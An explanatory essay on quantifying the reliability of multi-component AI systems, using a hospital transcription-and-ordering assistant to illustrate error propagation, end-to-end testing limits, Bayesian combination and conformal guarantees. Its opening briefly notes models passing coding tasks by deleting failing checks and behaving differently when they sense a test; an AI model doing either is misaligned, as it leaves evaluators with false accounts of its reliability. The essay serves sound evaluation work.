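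A precise score can also be wrong in this way for reasons other than contamination. A model may have found the answers online or passed a coding task by deleting the checks it failed. It may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests it is being tested. More questions of the same kind would not correct these errors either.

Generalized accuracy doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only questions similar to those in the test, and "similar" can be hard to define. In NIST's results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, how difficult the writers thought a question was had little to do with how difficult it was for the models. A model that answers most of the questions labelled "expert" may therefore still fail some that people consider easier.

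An assessor can still include such doubts in the calculation as a separate term. Suppose the hospital thinks that the gap between the transcriber's test accuracy and its accuracy in real consultations is about as likely to be positive as negative, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the transcriber passes 97% of *n* independent tests, the total standard deviation in percentage points is

√(2² + 97 × 3/*n*)

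This is 2.6 points with 100 tests, 2.1 with 1,000 and 2.0 with 10,000. Beyond the first thousand, further tests are almost worthless.

The 2 points can't be estimated from a benchmark score. The best evidence would be a comparison of test scores with later results in real consultations, ideally for several transcribers. A hospital without such records has to rely on judgment, but it can rely on it less if doctors mark a random sample of real consultations, even a small one. A sample of 100 would measure the transcriber's real accuracy with a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is more precise than any number of benchmark recordings could achieve here.

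## Do component scores still hold inside the assembled system?

Suppose the hospital had tested both components enough to know that its transcriber produces a faulty transcript in exactly 10% of consultations and its drafting model gets the orders wrong on exactly 2% of correct transcripts. The hospital still couldn't calculate how often the pair fails, because neither test measured the drafting model's error rate on faulty transcripts.

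Let *t* be the share of transcripts that are faulty, *d*₀ the drafting model's error rate on correct transcripts, and *d*₁ its error rate on faulty ones. The pair's failure rate is

(1 − *t*)*d*₀ + *td*₁

A drafting model that uses the rest of the conversation to spot an implausible dose might get the orders wrong on only 5% of faulty transcripts. The pair would then fail in 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 2.3% of consultations. A model that copies whatever it reads might get the orders wrong on 60% of faulty transcripts, and the pair would then fail in 7.8% of consultations. If the limit is a 5% failure rate, only the first pair would pass, although both pairs have identical component scores.

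Multiplying the two success rates gives a failure rate of 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 = 11.8%, which assumes that every faulty transcript leads to a wrong order. Even this may not be the worst case, because it still relies on the drafting model's 2% failure rate. The model's testers may have used typed transcripts with punctuation and speaker labels, and the transcriber may leave out both even when it gets every word right. If that raises *d*₀ to 8%, and *d*₁ is 60%, the pair fails in 13.2% of consultations. More tests on typed transcripts would narrow the interval around the 2% without measuring how often the drafting model fails on the transcriber's output.

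Measuring the missing rate takes fairly few transcripts, because any error in *d*₁ is multiplied by *t*. If the hospital runs the drafting model on 100 faulty transcripts, the standard error of *d*₁ is at most 5 percentage points, which contributes at most half a point to the standard error of the pair's failure rate. The hospital can get these transcripts from the transcriber's own tests, since 1,000 recordings should yield about 100 faulty ones.

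### Injected errors in a simulated car

Researchers can also create faulty inputs deliberately. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, did this with the software that a self-driving car uses to detect objects and work out where they are. They distinguish primary errors, which a component makes by itself, from propagated errors, which a faulty input triggers. In their model, a component's error rate at time *t* is

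*λ*(*t*) = *λ*⁰ + Σ *α* exp(−*β*(*t* − *t*ⱼ))

where *λ*⁰ is the rate of primary errors and the sum runs over earlier errors in the previous stage, at times *t*ⱼ. Each of those errors immediately raises the rate by *α*, and the effect fades at a speed set by *β*.

Pan and colleagues simulated a system in which two upstream components each make 0.2 errors per unit of time, and each of these errors causes 0.3 downstream errors on average. They chose these values to roughly match error rates from earlier work. The downstream component also makes 0.5 errors of its own per unit of time, so its total is 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Testing the downstream component on perfect inputs would miss about a fifth of these errors.

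They then used a physics-based driving simulator. To imitate snow, rain and fog, they made the camera-based detector fail with a probability of 40% to 60% and the laser-based detector 25% to 60%. They ran seven scenarios 30 times each, for 200 seconds a run. They fitted their propagation model to the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of location errors in the last 20. Their model was clearly more accurate than simpler models that ignored propagation when the bad weather came and went, but about equally accurate when it was constant.

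This makes sense, because upstream errors that occur at a steady rate become part of the downstream component's normal error rate, so a single measured rate works until conditions upstream change. But the simpler models extrapolated from location errors in the assembled car, so the experiment doesn't show how wrong an estimate chained from isolated tests would be. Pan and colleagues note that public datasets usually cover either single components or whole vehicles, and that such separate data can't show how errors spread from one component to another.

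### Failures that no component test would catch

Some failures occur even though each component does what its own tests require. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a company whose search tool matched queries to documents by comparing numerical representations of their text. A scheduled job recomputed the documents' representations with a new model, but users' queries still went through the old one. The search tool kept returning the usual number of documents, most of them now irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. No one investigated until nine days had passed and a user had complained.

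The example comes from a collection of 150 incidents, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from a few companies. Paul and Nandy classify 51% of the incidents as silent, meaning the system passed its health checks while giving wrong outputs. Staff took an average of 4.2 days to detect silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In 34% of incidents, a failure in one component grew worse as it passed through others.

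These percentages are shares of the collected incidents, not failure rates. An incident qualified only if the system had at least two interacting AI components, someone had documented the root cause, and the failure had affected users or alerted the staff on call. The collection therefore omits silent failures that nobody noticed, so their true share may be higher. The researchers also assigned every incident to a boundary between components, so the collection can't show how many failures began and ended inside one component. It does show that failures at these boundaries happen in working products and can last for days.

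Paul and Nandy also injected faults into a test system with six components. Without a mechanism to cut off failing components, a fault reached 3.8 components on average. Quality checks on the outputs passed between components caught 73% of silent failures, though this result comes from a single design tested in a laboratory.

### One agent and a team of nine

A component's behaviour can also change because it has a different job in the assembled system. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams built from the same model. In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts and eight coders did one part each.

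In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget allowed treatment for only 14. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, so it partly measured which goal the agents put first.

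A second task was to recommend news articles. Here too, the safety goal of avoiding misinformation conflicted with a business goal of attracting views. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

| Model | Change in sepsis safety score, team against single agent (points) | Change in news safety score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
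| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | −14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 | −15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest drop on one task and the smallest on the other. An assessor could not have predicted the team's score from the single agent's score, or the drop on one task from the drop on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data or to fix a harmful result when they saw one. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random,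 so the adjustment doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. On the news task, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the difference.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one coder in charge of the safety of the whole program. For Mythos Preview, this raised the team's sepsis score by 84 points. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the team without this remedy caught at most about 16% of sepsis cases on average, compared with roughly 60% to 75% for the single agent.

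All five models came from one developer, and tasks with compatible goals might produce smaller gaps. But no error bar on the single-agent score would have covered a 59-point drop, because that score was accurate for an agent working alone.

### How many end-to-end tests are enough?

Running the whole system includes all these effects, whether or not anyone has thought of them. The difficulty is the number of runs. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

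(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three says that n trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. A hundred such trials support a limit of about 3%, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 failure-free trials, as it did for the two checkers. A hospital with 100 consultations a day would need 300 days, during which doctors check every order and nobody changes the software. If one order goes wrong, the 3 becomes 4.7, and the requirement rises to about 47,000 consultations.

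The bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Xia and colleagues warn that a system may save a poorly supported result and rely on it later, so that early errors compound. A trial that starts every consultation with a perfect patient record will miss these compounding errors if the hospital assistant reads its own past entries.

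Littlewood and Strigini were concerned with far lower failure rates, such as the requirement that critical aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and its failure rate *λ* is constant but unknown. If every rate was equally likely at the start, the posterior density of *λ* is *t*₀ exp(−*λt*₀). For a known rate, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is exp(−*λt*). Averaging over the posterior gives

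P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a 95% chance of running another 53. It would need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of running a billion more without a failure.

An assessor who already has good reason to trust the program needs less testing, but that trust also needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that mathematical proofs, the record of similar products and the quality of the development process would, even together, only slightly raise the level of reliability that can be demonstrated. They advised designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which safety-critical software could never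 be credited with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand.

The limit comes from the amount of evidence, so newer AI doesn't remove it. Simulation can make 30,000 trials practical if the simulator is realistic. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

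### Combining component tests with end-to-end tests

When end-to-end runs are scarce, an assessor can combine them with component results. One way is to rerun the earlier Monte Carlo simulation and give more weight to draws that fit the end-to-end results. *Bayesian Statistics* (2024), a review for reliability engineers, describes a simple Monte Carlo method for a related case, in which engineers model a system through its components but have only system-level data.

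Component tests usually improve an estimate of a system's reliability less than the same number of full-system tests would. This was true in an example from *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007), which combines 10 tests of a full system with 20 tests of each of its three components. The hospital assistant's three components each passed 98 of 100 tests, but those 300 tests provide only about as much information as 100 end-to-end runs. Even that estimate assumes that the components fail independently and that the assistant fails only when one of them does.

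If component scores don't hold inside the assembled system, combining them with pilot data can hide the problem. Suppose 20 of 100 pilot consultations end with a wrong order. Based on the component scores, we would expect about 9, with only about a 1% chance of 20 or more. A combined analysis that ignores this conflict estimates the failure rate at about 14%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 19%, which excludes the 20% measured in the pilot.

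The assessor should instead add an unknown parameter to the model for the share of consultations that fail even though every component would have passed its own test. With a wide prior for this share, the estimate of the system's failure rate depends mostly on the pilot data. Comparing that estimate with the component scores then shows that about 12% to 13% of consultations that should have succeeded went wrong somewhere between the components (1 − 0.80/0.914). Engineers can use this figure to judge the size of the problem, but not to locate its source.

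Littlewood and Strigini explain why such an unknown is often missing. Engineers usually derive their model of how the parts work together from the design, so they assume that control passes between the parts as the designer planned and leave out mistakes in the plan.

### When the two levels of analysis agree

A system-level analysis of the pilot counts only how many consultations failed, while a component-level analysis also uses where each failure began. In 1994, Bier studied when the two analyses give the same posterior for the whole system, which is called perfect aggregation.

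Azaiez (2009), in *Aggregation in Decision Problems*, gives the exact condition for a chain in which a case reaches each stage only if it passed the one before. Every stage's success rate must have a Beta(*c*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ) prior, and the priors of neighbouring stages must satisfy

*c*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ₊₁ + *d*ᵢ₊₁

In a Beta prior, *c* acts like the number of past passes and *d* like the number of past failures. The condition therefore requires past passes at one stage to equal past trials at the next, as they would if the priors had come from running cases through the chain.

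Two stages are enough to see why this works. When *c*₁ = *c*₂ + *d*₂, the product of the two success rates has a Beta(*c*₂, *d*₁ + *d*₂) distribution. Now suppose that *k*₁ of *n* new cases pass stage 1, and *k*₂ of those also pass stage 2. Both sides of the condition increase by *k*₁, so it still holds, and the posterior for the whole chain is

Beta(*c*₂ + *k*₂, *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *n* − *k*₂)

The intermediate count *k*₁ has disappeared, so it doesn't matter at which stage the failures occurred.

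Components tested separately seldom meet the condition exactly, but they can come close. Suppose the transcriber and drafting model each passed 98 of 100 tests, and 10 of 100 pilot consultations then fail. With uniform priors before the component tests, the two sides of the condition are 99 and 102. The estimated failure rate for the pair is 7.9% if all ten failures began with the transcriber and 7.8% if they all began with the drafting model. If the transcriber had instead passed 9,800 of 10,000 tests, the two sides would be 9,801 and 102, and the estimates would be 3.6% if the failures began with the transcriber and 8.3% if they began with the drafting model. The 3.6% estimate is low because ten more failures barely change a transcriber failure rate based on 10,000 earlier tests.

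Azaiez shows how this can change a decision. In one example, a consulting firm accepts a request only if four experts approve it in turn. The firm wants its experts to see only requests with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. After two acceptances in six similar cases, the system-level estimate is 22.4%, so the firm would reject the next request without review. A component-level estimate could range from 19.1%, if the third expert made all four rejections, to 26.7%, if the fourth did.

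Azaiez and Bier concluded in *Aggregation Error in Bayesian Analysis of Reliability Systems* (1996) that some disagreement is almost inevitable, and that component-level analysis is more accurate but can require too many resources. Recording what each component of an AI system passes to the next during a pilot may require few resources. Finding the faulty stage can still take expert work, and some failures, such as the earlier mix-up over date formats, have no single faulty stage.

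### What to retest when one component changes

A better component can make the whole system worse. Suppose the old transcriber makes mistakes in 10% of consultations, but they are obvious nonsense, so the drafting model gets the orders wrong on only 20% of the faulty transcripts. A new transcriber makes mistakes in only 5% of consultations, but they look plausible and lead to wrong orders 90% of the time. If the drafting model also gets the orders wrong on 2% of correct transcripts, switching to the new transcriber raises the pair's failure rate from 3.8% to 6.4%. Littlewood and Strigini compare this to strengthening one part of a mechanical structure, which can shift the strain to a part that cannot bear it.

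The hospital therefore has to retest more than the component it replaces. If it installs a new drafting model, for example, it could proceed as follows:

| Part of the assistant | What the hospital needs to do |
|---|---|
| Transcriber | Keep the old results, unless the drafting model can send questions or corrections back to it |
| Drafting model | Test it on the transcriber's real output, including faulty transcripts |
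| Order-entry tool | Test it on the new model's orders, which may use different formats |
| Output checkers | Measure how often each misses the new model's errors, and how often both miss the same one |
| Whole assistant | Run new end-to-end trials |

The old end-to-end results came from the assistant before it was changed. They can inform the prior for the new version, but adding 30,000 old successes to the new trials would assume that the change made no difference. Littlewood and Strigini raise the same problem for repairs, because a fix can introduce a new fault and we may need another long run without failures to be confident that it hasn't. If a supplier updates its model every month, the hospital may never finish a 300-day trial on one version.

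## What can be passed on instead of a single value?

A supplier that updates its transcriber every month could send the hospital a new pass rate each time, but the hospital could not tell whether the rate came from 100 recordings or 10,000. The supplier has several better options.

| What the supplier passes on | What it contains | What it assumes | What the hospital gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw results | A pass or fail for each test, with its source and settings | The tests resemble real use | Freedom to choose its own prior and model |
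| Joint posterior draws | Thousands of rows, with one column per unknown rate | The supplier's model and prior are sound | The full shape of the uncertainty and the links between rates |
| Means and a covariance matrix | A mean and variance for each rate, and a covariance for each pair | The uncertainty is nearly normal and the system formula nearly linear | An approximate spread for the whole system |
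| Interval | Two limits and a confidence level | The sampling model is correct | Coverage for one rate at a time |
| Conservative bound | One limit and the partial beliefs behind it | Those beliefs are justified | A limit that holds for every prior that fits the beliefs |

Sending raw results can be as easy as writing "98 of 100" instead of "98%", although the hospital also needs to know how many doctors made the recordings. Suppliers that cannot share individual results can send posterior draws instead. These draws depend on the supplier's prior, so the supplier should state it.

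### Monte Carlo step by step

With distributions for the component rates, the hospital can calculate a distribution for the whole assistant as follows:

1. Write a formula or program that gives the system's failure rate when every component's rate is known.
2. List the unknowns and give each a distribution. An unknown that affects several components appears only once.
3. Draw one value for every unknown, or pick one complete row from a supplier's file of joint draws.
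4. Calculate the system's failure rate from those values and save it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, perhaps 10,000.
6. Read off the mean, the 95th percentile and the share of saved rates above the limit.

This is how the three components that each passed 98 of 100 tests gave a 28% probability of exceeding the 10% limit. The saved values show only the uncertainty about the rate. To forecast the number of failures in the next 1,000 consultations, the hospital would also draw that number at random after step 4. Murray and colleagues leave out this chance variation to keep their cyber-risk model simple. They mention a two-level simulation as a possible extension, with uncertain rates in an outer loop and chance outcomes in an inner one.

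The formula in step 1 must also account for steps that routes share. Suppose an attacker has two routes to a target, and both start with the same break-in, which works half the time. After the break-in, each route independently has a 40% chance of success. The attacker's overall chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6²) = 32%. Treating the full routes as independent, each with a 20% chance, would wrongly give 1 − 0.8² = 36%. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by calculating shared steps once.

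### Why draws must stay paired

Suppose a supplier used the same language model to grade both of the hospital's output checkers. Nobody knows exactly how many misses the grader overlooked, so both miss rates depend on that unknown. A file of only five joint draws might look like this:

| Draw | Checker A's miss rate | Checker B's miss rate | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% | 0.20% |
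| 3 | 6% | 7% | 0.42% |
| 4 | 10% | 11% | 1.10% |
| 5 | 18% | 19% | 3.42% |
| Mean | 8% | 9% | 1.04% |

The last column assumes that the checkers miss errors independently once their rates are known. Shuffling checker B's column preserves each column's mean, spread and shape, so checking either column alone would not expose the error. But the average joint miss rate over all possible shuffles is 8% × 9% = 0.72%, almost a third too low. The missing 0.32 percentage points came from the covariance between the columns, which shuffling removes.

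Shuffling can also make the result look too uncertain. In the earlier pilot, the hospital inferred the drafting model's success rate from the assistant's overall results, so joint draws with a high rate for the drafting model tend to have low rates for the other two components. The product of the three rates therefore stays near 80%, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. Shuffling the drafting model's column would raise that to about 3.0 points.

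Two suppliers working separately cannot produce paired draws, even if both used the same grader. To model the shared error, the hospital would need raw results from both, along with tests of the grader. Murray and colleagues handle known shared causes, such as an attacker's skill, by adding each cause to the model as a separate unknown. They expect more people to attempt attacks that are likely to work, but they do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success. If the two rise together, leaving out the link understates the expected loss.

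### Means and covariances

A covariance matrix is much smaller than a file of draws. If *gᵢ* is the slope of the system's failure rate with respect to component *i*'s rate, and *Cᵢⱼ* is the covariance between the rates of components *i* and *j*, the variance of the system's failure rate is approximately

Σᵢ Σⱼ *gᵢgⱼCᵢⱼ*

For the three components that each passed 98 of 100 tests, this gives a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points if the rates are independent, which matches the simulation. If each pair of rates had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 3.8 points.

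The approximation works less well for rare failures, whose distributions are lopsided. The shared miss rate in the earlier example had a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 points. A normal distribution with those values gives a 16% probability that the miss rate is negative. It also puts the 95th percentile of the joint miss rate at about 7%, compared with 9% under the original distribution.

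Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, pass on means and variances within the assessment of a single image classifier. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate, for each cell, how often real inputs will fall in it and how often the classifier will misclassify them. They multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the products to get the overall error rate. They calculate its variance as if all the estimates were independent, and use the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation as an upper bound.

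The independence assumption is doubtful in their introductory example, a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing the observed data over about 50 cell widths, so neighbouring cells get their estimates from nearly the same data. If the errors in 100 cells have the same standard deviation, the standard deviation of their sum is 10 times as large when the errors are independent, but 100 times as large when they are perfectly correlated. The upper bound could therefore be too low if the classifier's mistakes cluster in one region.

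### Several guarantees at once

If a hospital has a 95% interval for each of *K* components, each interval has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong cannot exceed the sum of these chances. All the intervals are therefore correct together with probability at least

1 − 0.05*K*

The guaranteed minimum joint coverage is 85% for three components and zero for 20 or more. The true joint coverage may be higher. If the errors were independent, it would be 86% for three components and 36% for 20. If all the intervals were always right or wrong together, it would stay at 95%. But the hospital can't tell from a supplier's 95% label which of these applies.

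The Bonferroni correction restores the joint guarantee by dividing the permitted error among the intervals. Three intervals then need 98.3% confidence each, and 20 need 99.75%. The correction requires no assumption about dependence, but the intervals widen as the number of components grows.

Suppose 20 components work in series, and each fails 2 of 1,000 tests. Multiplying their pass rates gives a system failure rate of 3.9%. With uniform priors and independent rates, a Monte Carlo simulation puts the 95% upper limit at about 7.1%. The Bonferroni correction gives each component an upper limit of about 1.0%, and adding these gives about 20% for the system. A hospital that accepts failure rates up to 10% could therefore reject the system only because the Bonferroni method allows for all 20 components being near their worst plausible rates at once.

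### Markov chains with ranges of probability

Interval methods can also handle systems with loops. Suppose the hospital's checker sends any order it flags back to the drafting model for a new attempt. Let *e* be the chance that a draft is faulty, *m* the chance that the checker misses a faulty draft, and *a* the chance that it flags a sound one. On each attempt, a faulty order gets through with probability *em* and a sound one with probability (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*). Otherwise the process repeats. The share of finished orders that are faulty is therefore

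*em* / [*em* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)]

This is a small Markov chain, and it assumes that a new draft is as likely to be faulty as the first. *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2015) introduced the FACT tool for chains with unknown probabilities. FACT calculates an interval for each probability from the observed counts, derives a formula like the one above, and searches for the lowest and highest values the formula can take within those intervals. It assumes that the structure of the chain is correct and that the observations represent real use.

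Suppose 20 of 200 drafts are faulty, and the checker misses 10 of 100 faulty drafts and flags 5 of 100 sound ones. The point estimate for faulty finished orders is 1.2%. Wilson intervals at 98.3% confidence put the draft fault rate *e* between 6.0% and 16.2%, the miss rate *m* between 4.9% and 19.5%, and the false-alarm rate *a* between 1.8% and 13.1%. The formula rises with all three, so setting them all to their lowest or highest values gives its limits, 0.3% and 4.2%. A Monte Carlo simulation with uniform priors and independent rates gives a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 2.4%. If the maximum acceptable rate were 3%, the hospital would pass the system based on the simulation, but would need more data under the interval method.

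*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which a 99% interval of 0.76 to 0.98 for a web server's success rate is too wide to settle whether the rate is at least 0.92. The paper's tool, VERACITY, selects which component to test next, based partly on how sensitive the result is to each component and how much each test costs. In the hospital's case, checking 900 more faulty drafts would lower the upper limit from 4.2% to 2.7% if the miss rate stayed the same. Even 1,800 more tests of the drafting model would lower it only to 2.9%.

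The calculation can be slow. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* applied FACT to a neural network that guides aircraft along taxiways, using 11,108 labelled images. With single values, a model checker analysed 30 steps of taxiing in under 0.1 seconds, but FACT could analyse no more than four steps within two hours.

To get even that far, the researchers removed transitions that never occurred in the data. For example, none of 2,101 images of a plane angled one way led the network to report the opposite angle. By the rule of three, the true probability of that error could still be about 0.14%. Removing such transitions barely changed the intervals in a three-step comparison, but a rare mistake could matter more over a longer run.

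The interval model in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* gives a guarantee of the form "with confidence 1 − *α* in the data, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − *β*". This keeps the assessor's uncertainty separate from the system's failure rate. The guarantee requires all the model's intervals to be correct at once, but the printed algorithm divides *α* only by the number of possible answers, not by the number of true states as well. Its example, a simulated car climbing a hill, has 11 possible answers and 1,073 states, so a Bonferroni correction covering every interval would have to divide *α* by 11 × 1,073 = 11,803.

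The same difficulty affects the paper's method for checking whether the model still holds in a new environment. For each state, the method calculates the probability that the new error rates fall inside the old intervals, then takes the median across states. If ten states each have a 95% probability and the estimates are independent, the median is 95%, but the probability that the error rates for all ten states fall inside their intervals is only about 60%.

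### Bounds without a complete prior

If the hospital cannot justify any particular prior, it can pass on a probability box. This gives a lower and an upper curve for a cumulative distribution, which states the probability that a quantity is below each possible value. The assessor assumes only that the right distribution lies between the curves. For the three components that each passed 98 of 100 tests, the earlier priors gave probabilities of 28%, 14% and about 5% that the system's failure rate exceeds 10%. A probability box drawn around those results would give a range of about 5% to 28%. The box would need to be wider if the hospital also doubted that the three components' failure rates were independent.

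Murray and colleagues note that such methods represent uncertain beliefs clearly but can require a lot of computation. They chose ordinary distributions in a Bayesian network instead.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and other reliability researchers have developed, starts from a partial belief. For example, before testing, an assessor might be 90% sure that a component's failure rate is at most 0.1% and have no further opinion about it. If the component then passes *n* independent tests, the method calculates how confident the assessor can be that the failure rate is at most 1%.

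Many priors fit the assessor's belief, so the method finds the one that gives the least confidence. It places the 90% exactly at a failure rate of 0.1%, the value in that range that a run of passes supports least. It places the other 10% just above 1%, where the component breaks the limit but is still quite likely to pass the tests. In general, let *c* be the initial confidence that the rate is at most *ε*, and let *L* be a higher limit. The final confidence that the rate is at most *L* is then at least

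*c*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*c*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *c*)(1 − *L*)ⁿ]

With the assessor's values, 83 passes are enough for 95% confidence, compared with 299 in the classical calculation. The reduction comes entirely from the assessor's initial 90% confidence. An assessor who was only 50% sure would need 326 passes, because the worst prior would put the other half of the probability just above the limit. The bound is conservative about everything the assessor left unspecified, but it takes the 90% as given, so the result would be overconfident if that figure came from a supplier's marketing or from the same tests.

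### One guarantee for a whole pipeline

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage for individual outputs instead of estimating a failure rate. An evaluator scores how poorly each case in a calibration set fits the model, then uses the scores to set a threshold. With 1,000 cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If a new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning every ordering of the cases is equally likely, its score has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold.

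*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) extends this to pipelines. The scores of all the stages are at or below a common threshold exactly when the highest score is, so PASC records only the highest score for each case and sets one threshold. This gives a joint guarantee however the stages depend on each other.

Kotte tested PASC on a pipeline that finds names in news text, links them to entries in a knowledge base, and sorts them into 18 types. The experiment used 1,000 sentences for calibration and 500 for testing, with a 90% target.

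| Method | Joint coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 90% threshold for each stage | 86.5% | 1.083 |
| Bonferroni correction | 93.4% | 1.083 |
| PASC | 96.4% | 1.083 |

Set size is the average number of answers a method leaves open, so PASC did not get its higher coverage by listing more answers. In a partly synthetic test with six stages, separate thresholds gave joint coverage of about 53%, which matches six independent stages with 90% coverage each (0.9⁶).

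The results are weaker evidence for PASC than they appear. PASC's 96.4% coverage is surprisingly high, because its theorem limits expected coverage to about 90.1% when no scores are tied. Its coverage was also 96.4% with a 95% target, which suggests that many sentences had tied or nearly tied scores. With an 80% target, its coverage was only 76.6%, compared with 88.7% for Bonferroni. With calibration sets of 200 and 500 sentences, Bonferroni had slightly higher coverage than PASC and slightly larger prediction sets.

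The exchangeability assumption may also have failed. Kotte mixed the calibration and test sentences and split them again at random 200 times. Across these splits, the name-finding stage averaged 95.0% coverage against a 95% target, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Its coverage on the original split was 90.6%, more than three standard deviations lower, so the original calibration and test sentences probably differed. In use, a change of hospital, microphone or model could also break the assumption.

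A more serious problem for a safety claim is that Kotte's coverage does not measure correctness. Conformal methods normally score the correct answer, so coverage means that the set contains it. Kotte's scores instead measure the pipeline's uncertainty about its own preferred answers. A wrong answer given with high confidence gets a low score and counts as covered, so 96.4% coverage does not mean that 96.4% of the outputs were right.

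Even with scores based on correct answers, the guarantee would hold only on average over all cases. PASC covered every sentence in the easiest four-fifths of the test set but only 82% in the hardest fifth. The method also requires running every calibration case through the whole pipeline. A hospital could use it to decide which outputs to send to a doctor, but not to combine results from suppliers that had tested their components on different recordings.

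### Adding the spread of two agents

The two formulas from Gao and colleagues for the spread of a pipeline are much simpler. Both are special cases of the standard deviation of a sum. For two agents whose scores have standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ and correlation *ρ*, it is

√(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂)

Setting *ρ* to 0 gives the independence formula, and setting it to 1 gives the worst case. A negative *ρ* makes the last term negative, so the independence formula overstates the standard deviation of a sum, contrary to the paper's warning. The warning would be correct for a difference, where the last term changes sign. The difference between the coding and browsing agents' scores, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.085 when *ρ* is −0.5, compared with 0.072 under independence. An assessor therefore needs to know how the system combines its components before deciding whether the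 independence formula is conservative.

The inputs are also a poor guide to the reliability of a pipeline. The paper's standard deviation for the coding agent, 0.031, measures how much sentiment about the agent varies between online platforms. The overall quality score combines benchmark results with popularity, sentiment and the health of the agent's software project. Adding the spreads for two agents doesn't measure uncertainty about how often one will fail on the other's output. Gao and colleagues tested the formulas on synthetic pipelines with chosen correlations, not on working pipelines.

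In their work on individual agents, intervals with a nominal coverage of 80% covered the scores of the 15 most volatile agents only 64.6% of the time. Calibrating that group separately raised its coverage to 80.4% but made the intervals 22% wider. Similarly, a supplier's intervals may have the right coverage across its products as a whole but not for the one the hospital buys.

### Distributions that look too exact

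A distribution can still leave out important uncertainty. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) calculates the probability that a taxiing aircraft stays within 2 metres of the runway's centreline. Its model carries a full distribution of the aircraft's position from each moment to the next. The next position depends on the current position, which is divided into nine ranges, and on the neural network's estimates of position and heading, which are divided into six and three ranges. That makes 162 combinations, each with nine possible results, so the model needs 1,458 transition probabilities.

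Asaadi and colleagues set each transition probability to a single best estimate from simulations, so their distribution shows where the aircraft might be if those probabilities were exactly right. To include uncertainty about the probabilities, they could draw a new table of them for each run of a Monte Carlo simulation. The probabilities for combinations with little data would then vary more between runs than those for combinations with plenty.

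A distribution can also be too narrow at the extremes. Murray and colleagues explain that their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about an average, not the full variation between attacks. They expect their method to understate total risk when a few attacks cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling these extreme cases separately.

More simulation runs don't fix weak inputs. With 10,000 draws, the Monte Carlo error in the hospital's 28% probability of exceeding its limit is about half a percentage point, and a million draws would reduce it to about 0.04 points. But the decimals in a reported "28.04%" would reflect only the precision of the simulation, and a different prior could change the answer by more than 20 points.

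## When is a single value good enough?

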